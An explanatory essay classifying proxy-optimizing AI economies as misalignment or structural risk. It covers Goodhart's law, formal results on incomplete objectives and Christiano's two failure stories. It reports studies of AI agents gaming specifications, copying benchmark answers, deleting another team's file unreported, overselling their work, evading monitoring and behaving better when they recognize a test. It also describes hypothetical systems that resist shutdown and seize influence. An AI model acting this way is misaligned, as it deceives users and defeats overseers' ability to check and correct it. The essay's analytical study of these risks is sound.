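# Classifying proxy-optimizing AI economies as misalignment or structural risk

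## The scenarios, and what "misalignment" and "structural risk" mean

In a proxy-optimizing AI economy, many AI systems make most of the decisions in the economy and its public institutions by optimizing proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that an organization or machine pursues in place of a goal that is harder to measure, as when a company pursues profit in place of value to its customers. Some AI safety researchers think people could lose control of such an economy without any machine seizing power, but they disagree about what kind of failure that would be. Some call it misalignment because the AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Others call it structural risk because the harm comes from the incentives that companies, voters and governments act under, not from any single faulty system.

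Suppose a city hands much of its police work to an AI system that takes residents' reports, classifies them and directs patrols. Its developers have trained it to reduce the number of reported crimes. Better patrols reduce the number a little. A longer reporting form reduces it further, and so does a message telling burglary victims how rarely anyone recovers stolen goods. Burglary reports fall, but burglaries continue as before. The city has confused reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime. *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), includes this pair in its list of easy-to-measure goals and their hard-to-measure counterparts.

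An engineer looking at this case would probably say that the developers chose the wrong objective. They wanted fewer crimes but rewarded fewer reports, and the system learned to lower reports by means other than preventing crimes. On this view, the fix is technical. The developers could base the reward on something closer to safety, perhaps a survey that asks residents about crimes they never reported, or they could train the system to avoid tricks that residents would object to.

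A political scientist might begin with the city government. The mayor campaigns on the crime figures, the council uses them to set the police budget, and the supplier hopes they will win it another contract. If one engineer corrects the objective, reported crime jumps, the newspapers notice, and the city buys from a competitor the next year. On this account, the incentives of the mayor, council and supplier led to the wrong objective, and they will do so again for as long as they remain in place.

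Police forces have behaved in much the same way without AI. In Britain, official inspectors found that more than 800,000 reported crimes a year, about one in five, went unrecorded (Micheli, 2014, *How Measures Drive Behaviours*). The inspectors were told that middle managers' pressure to hit crime-reduction targets was limiting the number of crimes logged. The targets explain only part of the one-in-five figure, which covers under-recording from every cause. A year earlier, a parliamentary investigation had found police routinely asking victims not to file complaints.

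Investigators of the police department in Washington, D.C., have split the same way as the engineer and the political scientist. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee, in *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025), blamed the police chief, who it said had pressured commanders to manipulate crime data and at times directed them to. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General, in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), examined policies, supervision, training and information systems. It found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of internal controls but, according to Fields (2026) in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, gave no indication of fraud or intent. Neither inquiry settles the matter. The committee found no grounds for charging anyone, the Associated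 Press (2025) noted, and the inspector general did not test whether the published figures were accurate, according to NOTUS in *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. The two findings are also compatible. The department closed its independent unit for checking crime reports in 2013, and such units exist partly to make it harder to act on pressure from above.

AI may matter more than these cases suggest, because AI systems may not share the motives of human officers. In a model by the political scientist Laurel Eckhouse, monitoring by metrics leads even police who care about the public interest to concentrate on work that does not serve it, so good motives may not be enough for AI systems either. But an officer has a career to protect, and it is not obvious that an AI system must have anything like one. Developers also have some choice over what a system pursues,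 which no police chief has over recruits.

### From one police department to an economy

The larger scenario extends the police case to a whole society. In Christiano's account, corporations pursue profit until this mostly means manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies but are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. Lawmakers optimize legislation to look as if it addresses real problems, and it ends up damaging people's ability to perceive those problems. People notice some of this and patch the proxies, but the patching eventually becomes too complex for human reasoning and is also left to automated trial and error.

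Christiano offered this scenario as a replacement for a more familiar one, in which a single powerful and malicious AI system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. A proxy-optimizing AI economy contains many systems, owned by different people and pursuing different measures, and none of them has to be hostile. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, but for a while they really do get richer, and informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether things are going well. The second half of the same post covers a different worry, AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes another route to a similar outcome, in which economies and states stop needing human work and therefore stop responding to human interests.

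### What "misalignment" covers

In its narrowest common sense, alignment is about motive. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system aligned with an operator, H, when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". This is usually called intent alignment. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its principal (the person or organization it acts for) likes them is still intent aligned, because it is trying to do what its principal wants. The stereotypical failure, which Christiano described on the podcast AXRP (2021), is a system working at cross purposes to people, such as one that pursues paperclips when they want human flourishing.

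Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what "what H wants" means. The police case also raises the question of who H is. By this definition, the system that discourages reports is aligned if H is a mayor who wants good figures and does not much care how they come about, but badly misaligned if H is the city's residents. A good part of the disagreement over labels comes from people choosing a different H without saying so. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, for the degree to which an economy, a state or an AI system satisfies what humans want. In that sense, an economy can be misaligned even if every machine in it does what its owner wants.

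*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways that training can give an AI system the wrong goal. Outer misalignment is a gap between what the developers want and the objective they train on. The police system is an example, because it was rewarded for fewer reports when its developers wanted fewer crimes. Inner misalignment is a gap between the training objective and the goal the system acquires. The paper illustrates this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The training objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that gives 1 for reaching anything red would produce identical scores in every training maze, so training scores can't distinguish the two. In a maze with blue doors and red clutter, the agent may head for the clutter.

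The example is a thought experiment. Hubinger and colleagues reserved "inner alignment" for learned systems that themselves search for high-scoring options. Later writers use the phrase for any system whose acquired goal differs from its training objective, and that looser sense is the useful one here.

Two further terms describe behaviour, and experimenters have observed both. Specification gaming is scoring well on flawed feedback without doing what the developers or users intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model can do this, one of which closely resembles the police case. A model works as a customer service agent and is told to send each customer a link for rating its performance at the end of the conversation. Other language models play the customers, some friendly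 and satisfied, others belligerent. The paper measures gaming by how much more often the agent leaves out the link when the customer is belligerent. Leaving it out keeps a likely bad rating from being counted, just as discouraging a burglary victim from filing a report keeps the burglary from being counted.

Every leading model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did it most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on reasoning tasks. The trained model in each pair gamed more, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. These are not the newest models, and the settings were designed to elicit gaming, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a real business would meet the problem. But the models gamed even though the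 experiment included no election, market rival or nervous police chief.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations outside its training data, and it can happen even when the training feedback was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too, steering skilfully around obstacles while repeatedly incurring penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They don't count that as goal misgeneralization, because the agent was not competently pursuing any goal.

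Specification gaming usually exploits an outer misalignment, and goal misgeneralization is close to the looser sense of inner misalignment. Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that one system can have a badly specified goal and also misgeneralize it. The proxy economy is mainly a case of outer misalignment, if it is misalignment at all, because its systems pursue the measure someone gave them, such as profit or a crime count.

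### Structural risk, and "systemic" beside it

In 2019, people commonly divided AI risks into misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with AI, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories consider only the last step in a long causal chain. They gave the example of the railways in 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one prominent reading of the First World War, helped cause the war by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. Historians still dispute this reading, but if it is right, the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so the harm they did fits neither category.

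Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk to the categories of misuse and accident. It covers harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors and that nobody can trace to one faulty actor or system. Misuse and accident each focus on one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. A structural account assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), adds alignment to this counterfactual test. It defines a structural harm as one that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's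 safety controls would not have prevented.

AI can change the situation people act in. For instance, it could make a country's hidden nuclear missiles easier to find, which would give even a defensive government a reason to strike early. Existing pressures can also shape AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

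Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that "structural" is better understood as a way of looking at any risk than as a third category alongside the other two, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much a change of incentives would reduce a particular risk. Their own list gives the same scenario both labels. Under risks with structural causes, they include certain "AI alignment failure stories" in which competition pushes capable, well-meaning people to hand over control, and they name the first half of Christiano's post as an example.

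"Systemic" is a less reliable word. Some authors use it as a near-synonym of "structural", as Kulveit and colleagues do in their subtitle. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) comes close to that sense, tying the risks to behaviour that emerges from interaction and can't be deduced from the separate components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act instead attaches systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) follows the Act in counting large-scale threats to entire societies or economies, regardless of how many people cause them. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which also works from the Act,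 includes chemical and biological dangers, which one malicious person could cause.

### What is in dispute, and what would count as evidence

The dispute is over whether the fault lies in the AI systems' objectives, in the arrangement they work within, or in both. Suppose we could either make every AI system try to do what its principal wants while leaving the incentives alone, or change the incentives while leaving the systems alone. The harm is "misalignment" if only the first change would prevent it, and "structural risk" if only the second would. If either change would prevent it, the harm required both faults, and choosing a label amounts to choosing the easier fix. If neither change would prevent it alone, each fault is enough to cause the harm, so both need to be fixed.

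Nobody can run this experiment on an economy, so the evidence has to come from smaller cases. Tests of single models bear on the systems' share of the fault. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to exploit particular features of a setting, gaming fell substantially but did not disappear, and the remaining gaming is hard to blame on an institution such as a city council. The British crime figures bear on the arrangement's share, because the officers there were human and had no training objective to get wrong. Perhaps the most telling evidence would be whether buyers keep, weaken or switch off a safer product when one is available. The Uber brake is one discouraging example, but it is hard to generalize from one company's decision under one chief executive.

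The tests also differ in scope, because the structural test concerns a change to *one* agent or system, while alignment researchers hope to change all of them. A harm could easily survive the correction of any single police system, because the city would buy another, and still vanish if every system on the market refused to suppress reports. Such a harm would be structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test and an alignment failure by Christiano's, without contradiction. Whether the proxy economy is like that is a substantive question, and Kulveit and colleagues think that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient.

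## Why optimizing a measure drives it away from the goal

Whichever label fits the police system, its failure began when someone put pressure on a number that had tracked crime fairly well until then. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people quote a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

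Neither wording explains why this happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) defined a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They described four ways this can happen, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### The four variants

Every measure contains some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing some of the largest errors. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Suppose a pension fund hires investment managers based on last year's returns, which depend on skill and luck. Assume that skill and luck vary equally and both follow bell curves. If a manager beat the average by ten points, about five of them probably came from skill. Hiring that manager is still sensible. The fund's only mistake would be to expect another ten points,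 which it can avoid by adjusting returns for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as apparently the easiest to beat.

The discount works less well when huge errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. With bell-curve errors, the effect is very weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The pension fund's top managers would then tend to be less skilled than those just below them, as might happen if each top manager had staked everything on one bet that paid off.

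Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. A delivery company might find, in records of deliveries that took one to five days, that customers are happier the sooner their parcels arrive. If an optimizer then pushes for delivery within one hour, drivers may start speeding and throwing parcels over fences, which no driver in the records had reason to do. The pattern may fail because the company fitted too simple a curve to its data, or because the world works differently past some threshold, in which case no amount of data from ordinary days would have revealed the danger.

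In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. If an energy company chooses sites for wind turbines by measured wind speed and builds enough turbines there, they will slow the wind and the measurements will no longer be accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long. A system that learns to predict quality may therefore give longer answers higher scores, and a model trained to raise those scores will write longer answers that are no more informative.

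In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different aims exploits the measure. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) cites the energy company Enron as an example. Some electricity markets use a known procedure to compute prices from what the available plants and lines can supply. An owner of plants or lines who understands the procedure can schedule maintenance to reduce supply and move prices in the owner's favour. In the best-known case, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

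The first three variants need only one optimizer with a flawed measure, so they fit fairly well under outer misalignment. The adversarial variant is harder to classify because the answer depends on who the other party is. An AI system that games its developers' reward looks misaligned, but an electricity company that games a market with software that follows its instructions looks like a case of bad incentives. Goodhart's law covers both cases, so showing that it applies to an economy does not show whether that economy is an example of misalignment or structural risk.

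### What an incomplete objective costs

A measure can diverge from a goal without doing much harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when the harm becomes serious. They studied a proxy that omits part of the goal, perhaps the most relevant case for an economy.

In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person acts only through a machine, whose objective, the proxy, rewards J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The proxy neither rewards nor penalizes the others. The machine changes the world step by step, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

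Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. To represent scarce attention, they cap the sum of the four squares at 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the designers measure only revenue and engagement quality, and the machine drives the other two to zero, the total is about 14. In their plot, true value rises, levels off and then falls, eventually ending below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers measure.

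Their first theorem shows that if such a process brings the world to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a measured attribute and raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

That does not yet prove harm, since life with the omitted attributes at their floors might be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is not. Pick any level of true value, however low. Optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring true value down to that level or below, provided two conditions hold:

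- For every level of value, the states that satisfy the resource limit and are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually breaking the limit or making things worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. How low it must be depends on the level of value in question.

Compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. Without it, a machine can maximize at least one incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

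Suppose a care home has ten units of staff effort to divide between measured quality m, such as complete records and clean rooms, and unmeasured quality u, such as time spent talking with residents. True value is the square root of m times u, so it is zero if the home puts no effort into u, even if its records are perfect. Three units are idle at the start. An AI scheduling system then raises m, first by using the idle units and then by taking effort from u.

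| Stage | m | u | Idle | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.16 |
| Idle effort used up | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Effort moved out of u | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Measure at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system first improves the home to the best state possible with ten units, then ruins it. True value doesn't drop below its starting level until m reaches about 8.9, so residents are better off than before anyone installed the system for roughly 86% of the measure's total rise.

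An inspector who visited during the first stage would see the measure and the residents' lives improve together. The inspector would see the same in a home where the system could never affect u, so early success is no evidence of later safety. The idle effort runs out at m = 5, but m keeps rising smoothly through that point. Watching the idle effort would be more useful, though in a whole economy it may be hard to say what counts as idle.

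Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies, and both would work in the care home example. One is to forbid the machine to change any omitted attribute. With u fixed at 5, the system has to stop at m = 5, the best possible outcome. The other is to revise the proxy as conditions change. At the start, a little more effort on m adds about two and a half times as much value as the same effort on u. At m = 5 the two add equal value, and beyond that effort on u adds more, so a manager who kept updating the target would switch in time. The general result for revised proxies requires that the machine waste no resources and that it change the world slowly compared with how fast people revise its objective. In a fast automated economy, the second requirement would probably become hard to meet before the first.

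### Why proxies can still be worth using

People use proxies for good reasons. Nobody can write down everything that makes a school or a hospital good, and a rough measure is often better than none. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that metrics are useful for measuring systems and motivating behaviour, and that the damage comes from applying them naively. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, acknowledges that we should pursue a proxy if we would lose more by discovering and pursuing what we really value than by pursuing the proxy.

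Neth accepts the first theorem but objects to the compactness condition in the second, partly because it is too weak to show that harm will actually happen. Suppose we care about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True value is x + y, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A machine that maximizes happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Compactness holds wherever the machine starts, but true value rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at x = y = 2 and falls from 6 to about 4.25 if it starts at x = y = 3.

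The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any scale of value with a worst possible point. Optimization plainly ruins the care home, but the home's value can't go below 0, so only the first of the two theorems applies.

Neth proposes replacing compactness with two conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best possible state keep at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, which is stricter, requires that some omitted attribute be above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than today. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. The care home meets both conditions, since residents now get some conversation and no amount of paperwork would make up for losing all of it.

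Actual Balance seems plausible for real economies too. Clean air and honest information are well above their floors, and it is hard to imagine a profit that would make up for losing either completely. The assumption that the optimizer pushes to the limit is less plausible. Laws, rival companies and stubborn customers all keep some attributes from falling, and Neth concedes that the optimizer's lack of control might prevent the failure, but thinks it unwise to count on that. The results also concern the long run and don't show how quickly the decline comes. They give reason to worry about an economy that keeps optimizing fixed proxies ever harder, but are much less useful for judging whether a particular company has already gone too far.

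One safeguard is to stop optimizing the proxy when things get worse. Neth thinks this is sensible for public policy and for AI, as long as people can tell that things are getting worse, know why, and know that the machine will let them switch it off. It is hard to tell whether things are getting worse because people use a proxy when the goal itself is difficult to measure.

### Several optimizers at once

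The model has one machine, but a proxy-optimizing AI economy has many. Manheim argued that multiple systems fail in ways a single optimizer doesn't, because each uses a simplified picture of the world that leaves out much of what the others will do.

In accidental steering, several systems together push the world past a point that none of them would have reached alone. Manheim's example is overfishing. Suppose twenty fleets share a fish stock that collapses if they catch more than 100 tonnes a year in total. Each fleet catches 4 tonnes, for a total of 80. Each then uses an AI system to raise its catch to 6 tonnes, which brings the total to 120, and the stock collapses. Every system measures its own fleet's catch correctly. The stock would collapse even if one fleet stayed in harbour, because the other nineteen would still catch 114 tonnes.

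This harm is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, but the proxy was also incomplete because each system's objective included its own catch and not the fish stock. Giving all twenty systems a better objective might have saved the fish, if the systems also had data on one another's catches and the owners were willing to give up the extra two tonnes.

Some interactions are so simple that nobody thinks to check them. Manheim describes two Amazon sellers whose programs priced the same biology book, each by a fixed rule based on the other's price. Together, the programs raised the price to tens of millions of dollars. Neither program had an elaborate goal, and presumably neither seller expected to sell a textbook at that price.

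Other failures involve waste or deception. Researchers who all want science to progress may spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done. Traders can place orders they intend to cancel, so that other traders' programs register demand that doesn't exist. A business can discourage its least satisfied customers from leaving reviews, as some models did in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' customer service test. In a market, though, the business itself may want to keep those ratings hidden, which misleads future customers.

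Having more optimizers can also help, because one company may profit from protecting an attribute that another neglects, as when a newspaper makes money by exposing a polluter. But this protects only what somebody measures and profits from, and even a large set of proxies can miss an attribute.

### Gaming by current models

The theory assumes a machine that always pursues its proxy. Whether real AI systems do the same is an empirical question. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where the proxy is whether the code passes its tests, and a careful auditor can check afterwards whether the agent did the work. Passing the tests without doing the work is a kind of specification gaming that researchers usually call reward hacking.

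In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 runs in which AI agents passed a task from one of five benchmarks. They counted a violation only when the record showed that the agent had knowingly used a specific bypass and that the bypass was connected with the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair real software projects, many agents found the finished repair in the project's version history and copied it. Among tasks that all the compared models passed, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for its later Fable 5, and from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 68% for its GPT-5.6 Sol.

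Then the rates fell sharply, to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the test set-ups differed in whether agents could reach the version history or the internet. OpenAI does claim that alignment improved, and credits changes ranging from the composition of its training data to how it grades models during reinforcement learning. In its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

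Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks. In one, three models had downloaded a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. After the researchers blocked network access, Fable 5 completed the task honestly in one of three attempts, and the other models failed every attempt. In another task, the researchers sealed the version history but overlooked a second copy of the protected material, which a model found in one of seven attempts. After they removed that copy too, no model reached the answer in further attempts. Closing the loophole stopped the cheating, but a model that declined to use it would have done the same, so in this small case an engineer could reasonably work on either the model or its environment.

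Asking models not to cheat has had mixed results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an independent evaluator, in which a model hacked 80% of attempts at a task. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. When the model was asked to use only the methods the designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. The more specific instructions from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues worked better.

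In inoculation prompting, a stranger remedy, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Anthropic had found that models which learned to hack rewards also became more prone to deception and sabotage. Rogero explains that a model that hacks with permission is at least following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. The method worked better than ordinary training on human feedback, but it has known gaps, and the researchers behind it recommend using it only alongside other safeguards.

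Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests agents on ordinary office and engineering chores across 25 scenarios, suggests that models now differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0%. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. Free space was easy to measure, but the other team's work, like conversation in the care home, was not.

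Some of the low rates may understate how often the models cheat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this and calls it very tentative. If it holds up, models may behave better in tests they recognize than in real work.

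There is also no settled trend with capability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, and that more capable models did not do so more often. How long an agent keeps optimizing does seem to matter. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between proxy score and real performance widened as agents received more steps, which is roughly what one would expect from the care home model.

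These tests differ greatly from an economy. Each gives one agent a task with a loophole, and the auditors can recognize cheating because they know what honest work would look like. No rival company gains from the cheating, and the tests don't track whether something valuable but unmeasured erodes over years. The repairs also depended on someone who controlled the test environment and wanted honest scores. The rates show that current systems will exploit a flawed measure, sometimes knowingly, but they don't show how often the measures used in business have exploitable flaws or whether anyone would correct them.

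The evidence on user approval is weaker, though it comes from a setting more like a market. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, and Neth points out that this can make the models sycophantic, meaning they flatter and agree with users because users like it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of public complaints about AI agents, classifies 328 of its 3,607 incidents as sycophancy. The reports are unverified and come from people who chose to complain, so they can't be used to estimate how common sycophancy is in ordinary use.

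Better evidence comes from records of real coding sessions, which the research group Transluce searched for agents that misled their users or weakened checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of agents "overselling", or claiming more success than they had, and evading monitoring, and that it judged nearly 2% of the transcripts severe. A benchmark's owner can audit a suspicious pass, but a customer who believes the agent's account will probably rate the agent well and use it again. The supplier then has little commercial reason to fix the problem until someone checks the work.

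## Christiano's two 2019 stories and their different classifications

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines a world where customers who can't judge an AI agent's work gradually lose the option of paying someone to check it, and describes two ways this could go wrong. In Part I, "You get what you measure", AI systems pursue the measures people gave them, which produces the proxy-optimizing AI economy. In Part II, some AI systems want influence for its own sake and eventually take it from people. Later writers have mostly put the two parts in separate categories, but Christiano thinks they interact.

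### Part I: the measures slip out of human control

Christiano begins with a voter called Bob. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or can build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for something that will influence him. Both methods depend on quick, easily measured results. There is no such result to show whether someone has helped Bob work out if Alice would bring about the society he wants, so the helper has to understand the question. Machine learning can search through a huge number of strategies, which helps far more with winning Bob's vote than with helping him decide. Companies and governments already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to strengthen that tendency.

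A measure and the goal it stands for may improve together at first, as they did in the care home, but later they diverge. The company that manipulates its customers and captures its regulators eventually turns to extortion and theft. A police system that aims for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security hides its own failures and coerces people who might complain. Advisers deceive investors about how much good their money does, and lawmakers pass laws that hide problems instead of solving them.

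The investors and lawmakers probably matter most, because they would have to stop the company and the police. Shareholders can't rein in a company if their advisers mislead them about it, and voters won't demand a law against something they can't see.

People do fight back for a while. Suppose the city bans the longer crime-report form and adds a survey that asks residents how safe they feel. The system learns to make residents feel safe, so the city restricts what it may tell them, and so on. Each patch helps, but eventually the measures and restrictions interact in so many ways that nobody can work out the next patch, and the city gives that job to an AI system too. The new system also learns by trial and error, so it needs its own score, perhaps the council's satisfaction with the figures over several years, and the city still has the same problem one level up.

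Political reform is also difficult. Many people sense that something is wrong, but they aim their campaigns badly. A country that slows its use of AI falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. It also looks poorer, and looking prosperous is one of the goals the AI systems are optimizing.

Eventually, the systems resist reform. Clarke (2020) explains in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* how this could happen without any hostility. If a police system has raised residents' reported sense of security, switching it off will lower that figure, so a system that pursues the figure has a reason to prevent being switched off. How it does so depends on how far ahead it plans. A system that minimizes only the number of complaints before the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't file any. A more general system could divide the reformers, or cut off funding for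 research on AI that pursues harder-to-measure goals.

Because people are getting richer in the meantime, they may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Some will argue that the AI systems' purposes are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Human values end up as one of many influences on the future, and not a particularly strong one. It isn't clear how bad that would be. Clarke lists possibilities from slow extinction to fairly worthwhile lives, and thinks Christiano had in mind a world better than today's but in which people control only a small part of what the future could offer.

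### Part II: some systems want influence

Part II begins with developers searching through enormous numbers of policies (a policy is whatever determines how a system acts in each situation) and keeping the ones that score well. Once some policies understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also score well, because pleasing the developers is a good way to get influence. A commenter on *What failure looks like* thought this sounded circular, and Christiano replied with an example. A competent policy whose very long-run goal is paperclips could reason that it should do well in training to get paperclips later, and training could then select it.

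Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking. A great many goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while few match the intended goal. But training changes successful policies a little at a time, so a system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. This advantage may disappear as systems become more sophisticated, because a slightly stronger tendency to seek influence could then improve the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

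Influence-seeking would be hard to remove afterwards. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get power. Inspectors are useful only while they can outthink the systems they inspect. Once people can't do that, AI has to do the inspecting, and training may make that AI seek influence too.

For a long time, the influence-seekers behave well. They run useful services, give reasonable policy advice and make money for their owners. Occasionally one fails visibly, such as when an automated company takes the money and runs, or a police system seizes resources and tries to stop officials from shutting it down. If people handle these small failures well enough, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as a warning.

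Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if a large number failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off the first failures. These push other systems into conditions unlike their training, and those systems fail too. The influence-seekers stop cooperating with human institutions because they have more to gain from controlling what comes after the catastrophe. They remain afterward, and people probably can't get rid of them, so rebuilding is harder than after an ordinary accident. The change could also be quiet; for example, military leaders might give an order and find that the machines ignore it.

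Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted this ending in the comments. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another. He added that the world's leaders could all launch coups at the same moment, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, answered that many Chinese commanders did break away during the warlord era, without especially strong coordination. Ngo later reread the post and became less confident in the scenario, because it was so vague about what the failing systems do and whether people could recover. His criticism seems fair, because Christiano gives a good reason to expect some influence-seekers but much less reason to expect them all to turn at the same time.

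### Separate categories for the two parts

From 2021, some writers on AI takeover classified the two stories as different kinds of misalignment. They treated Part I as outer misalignment, because the developers rewarded the wrong thing. They treated Part II as inner misalignment, because the systems acquire a goal that has little to do with the training objective, such as avoiding shutdown, so a better objective might not have prevented the problem.

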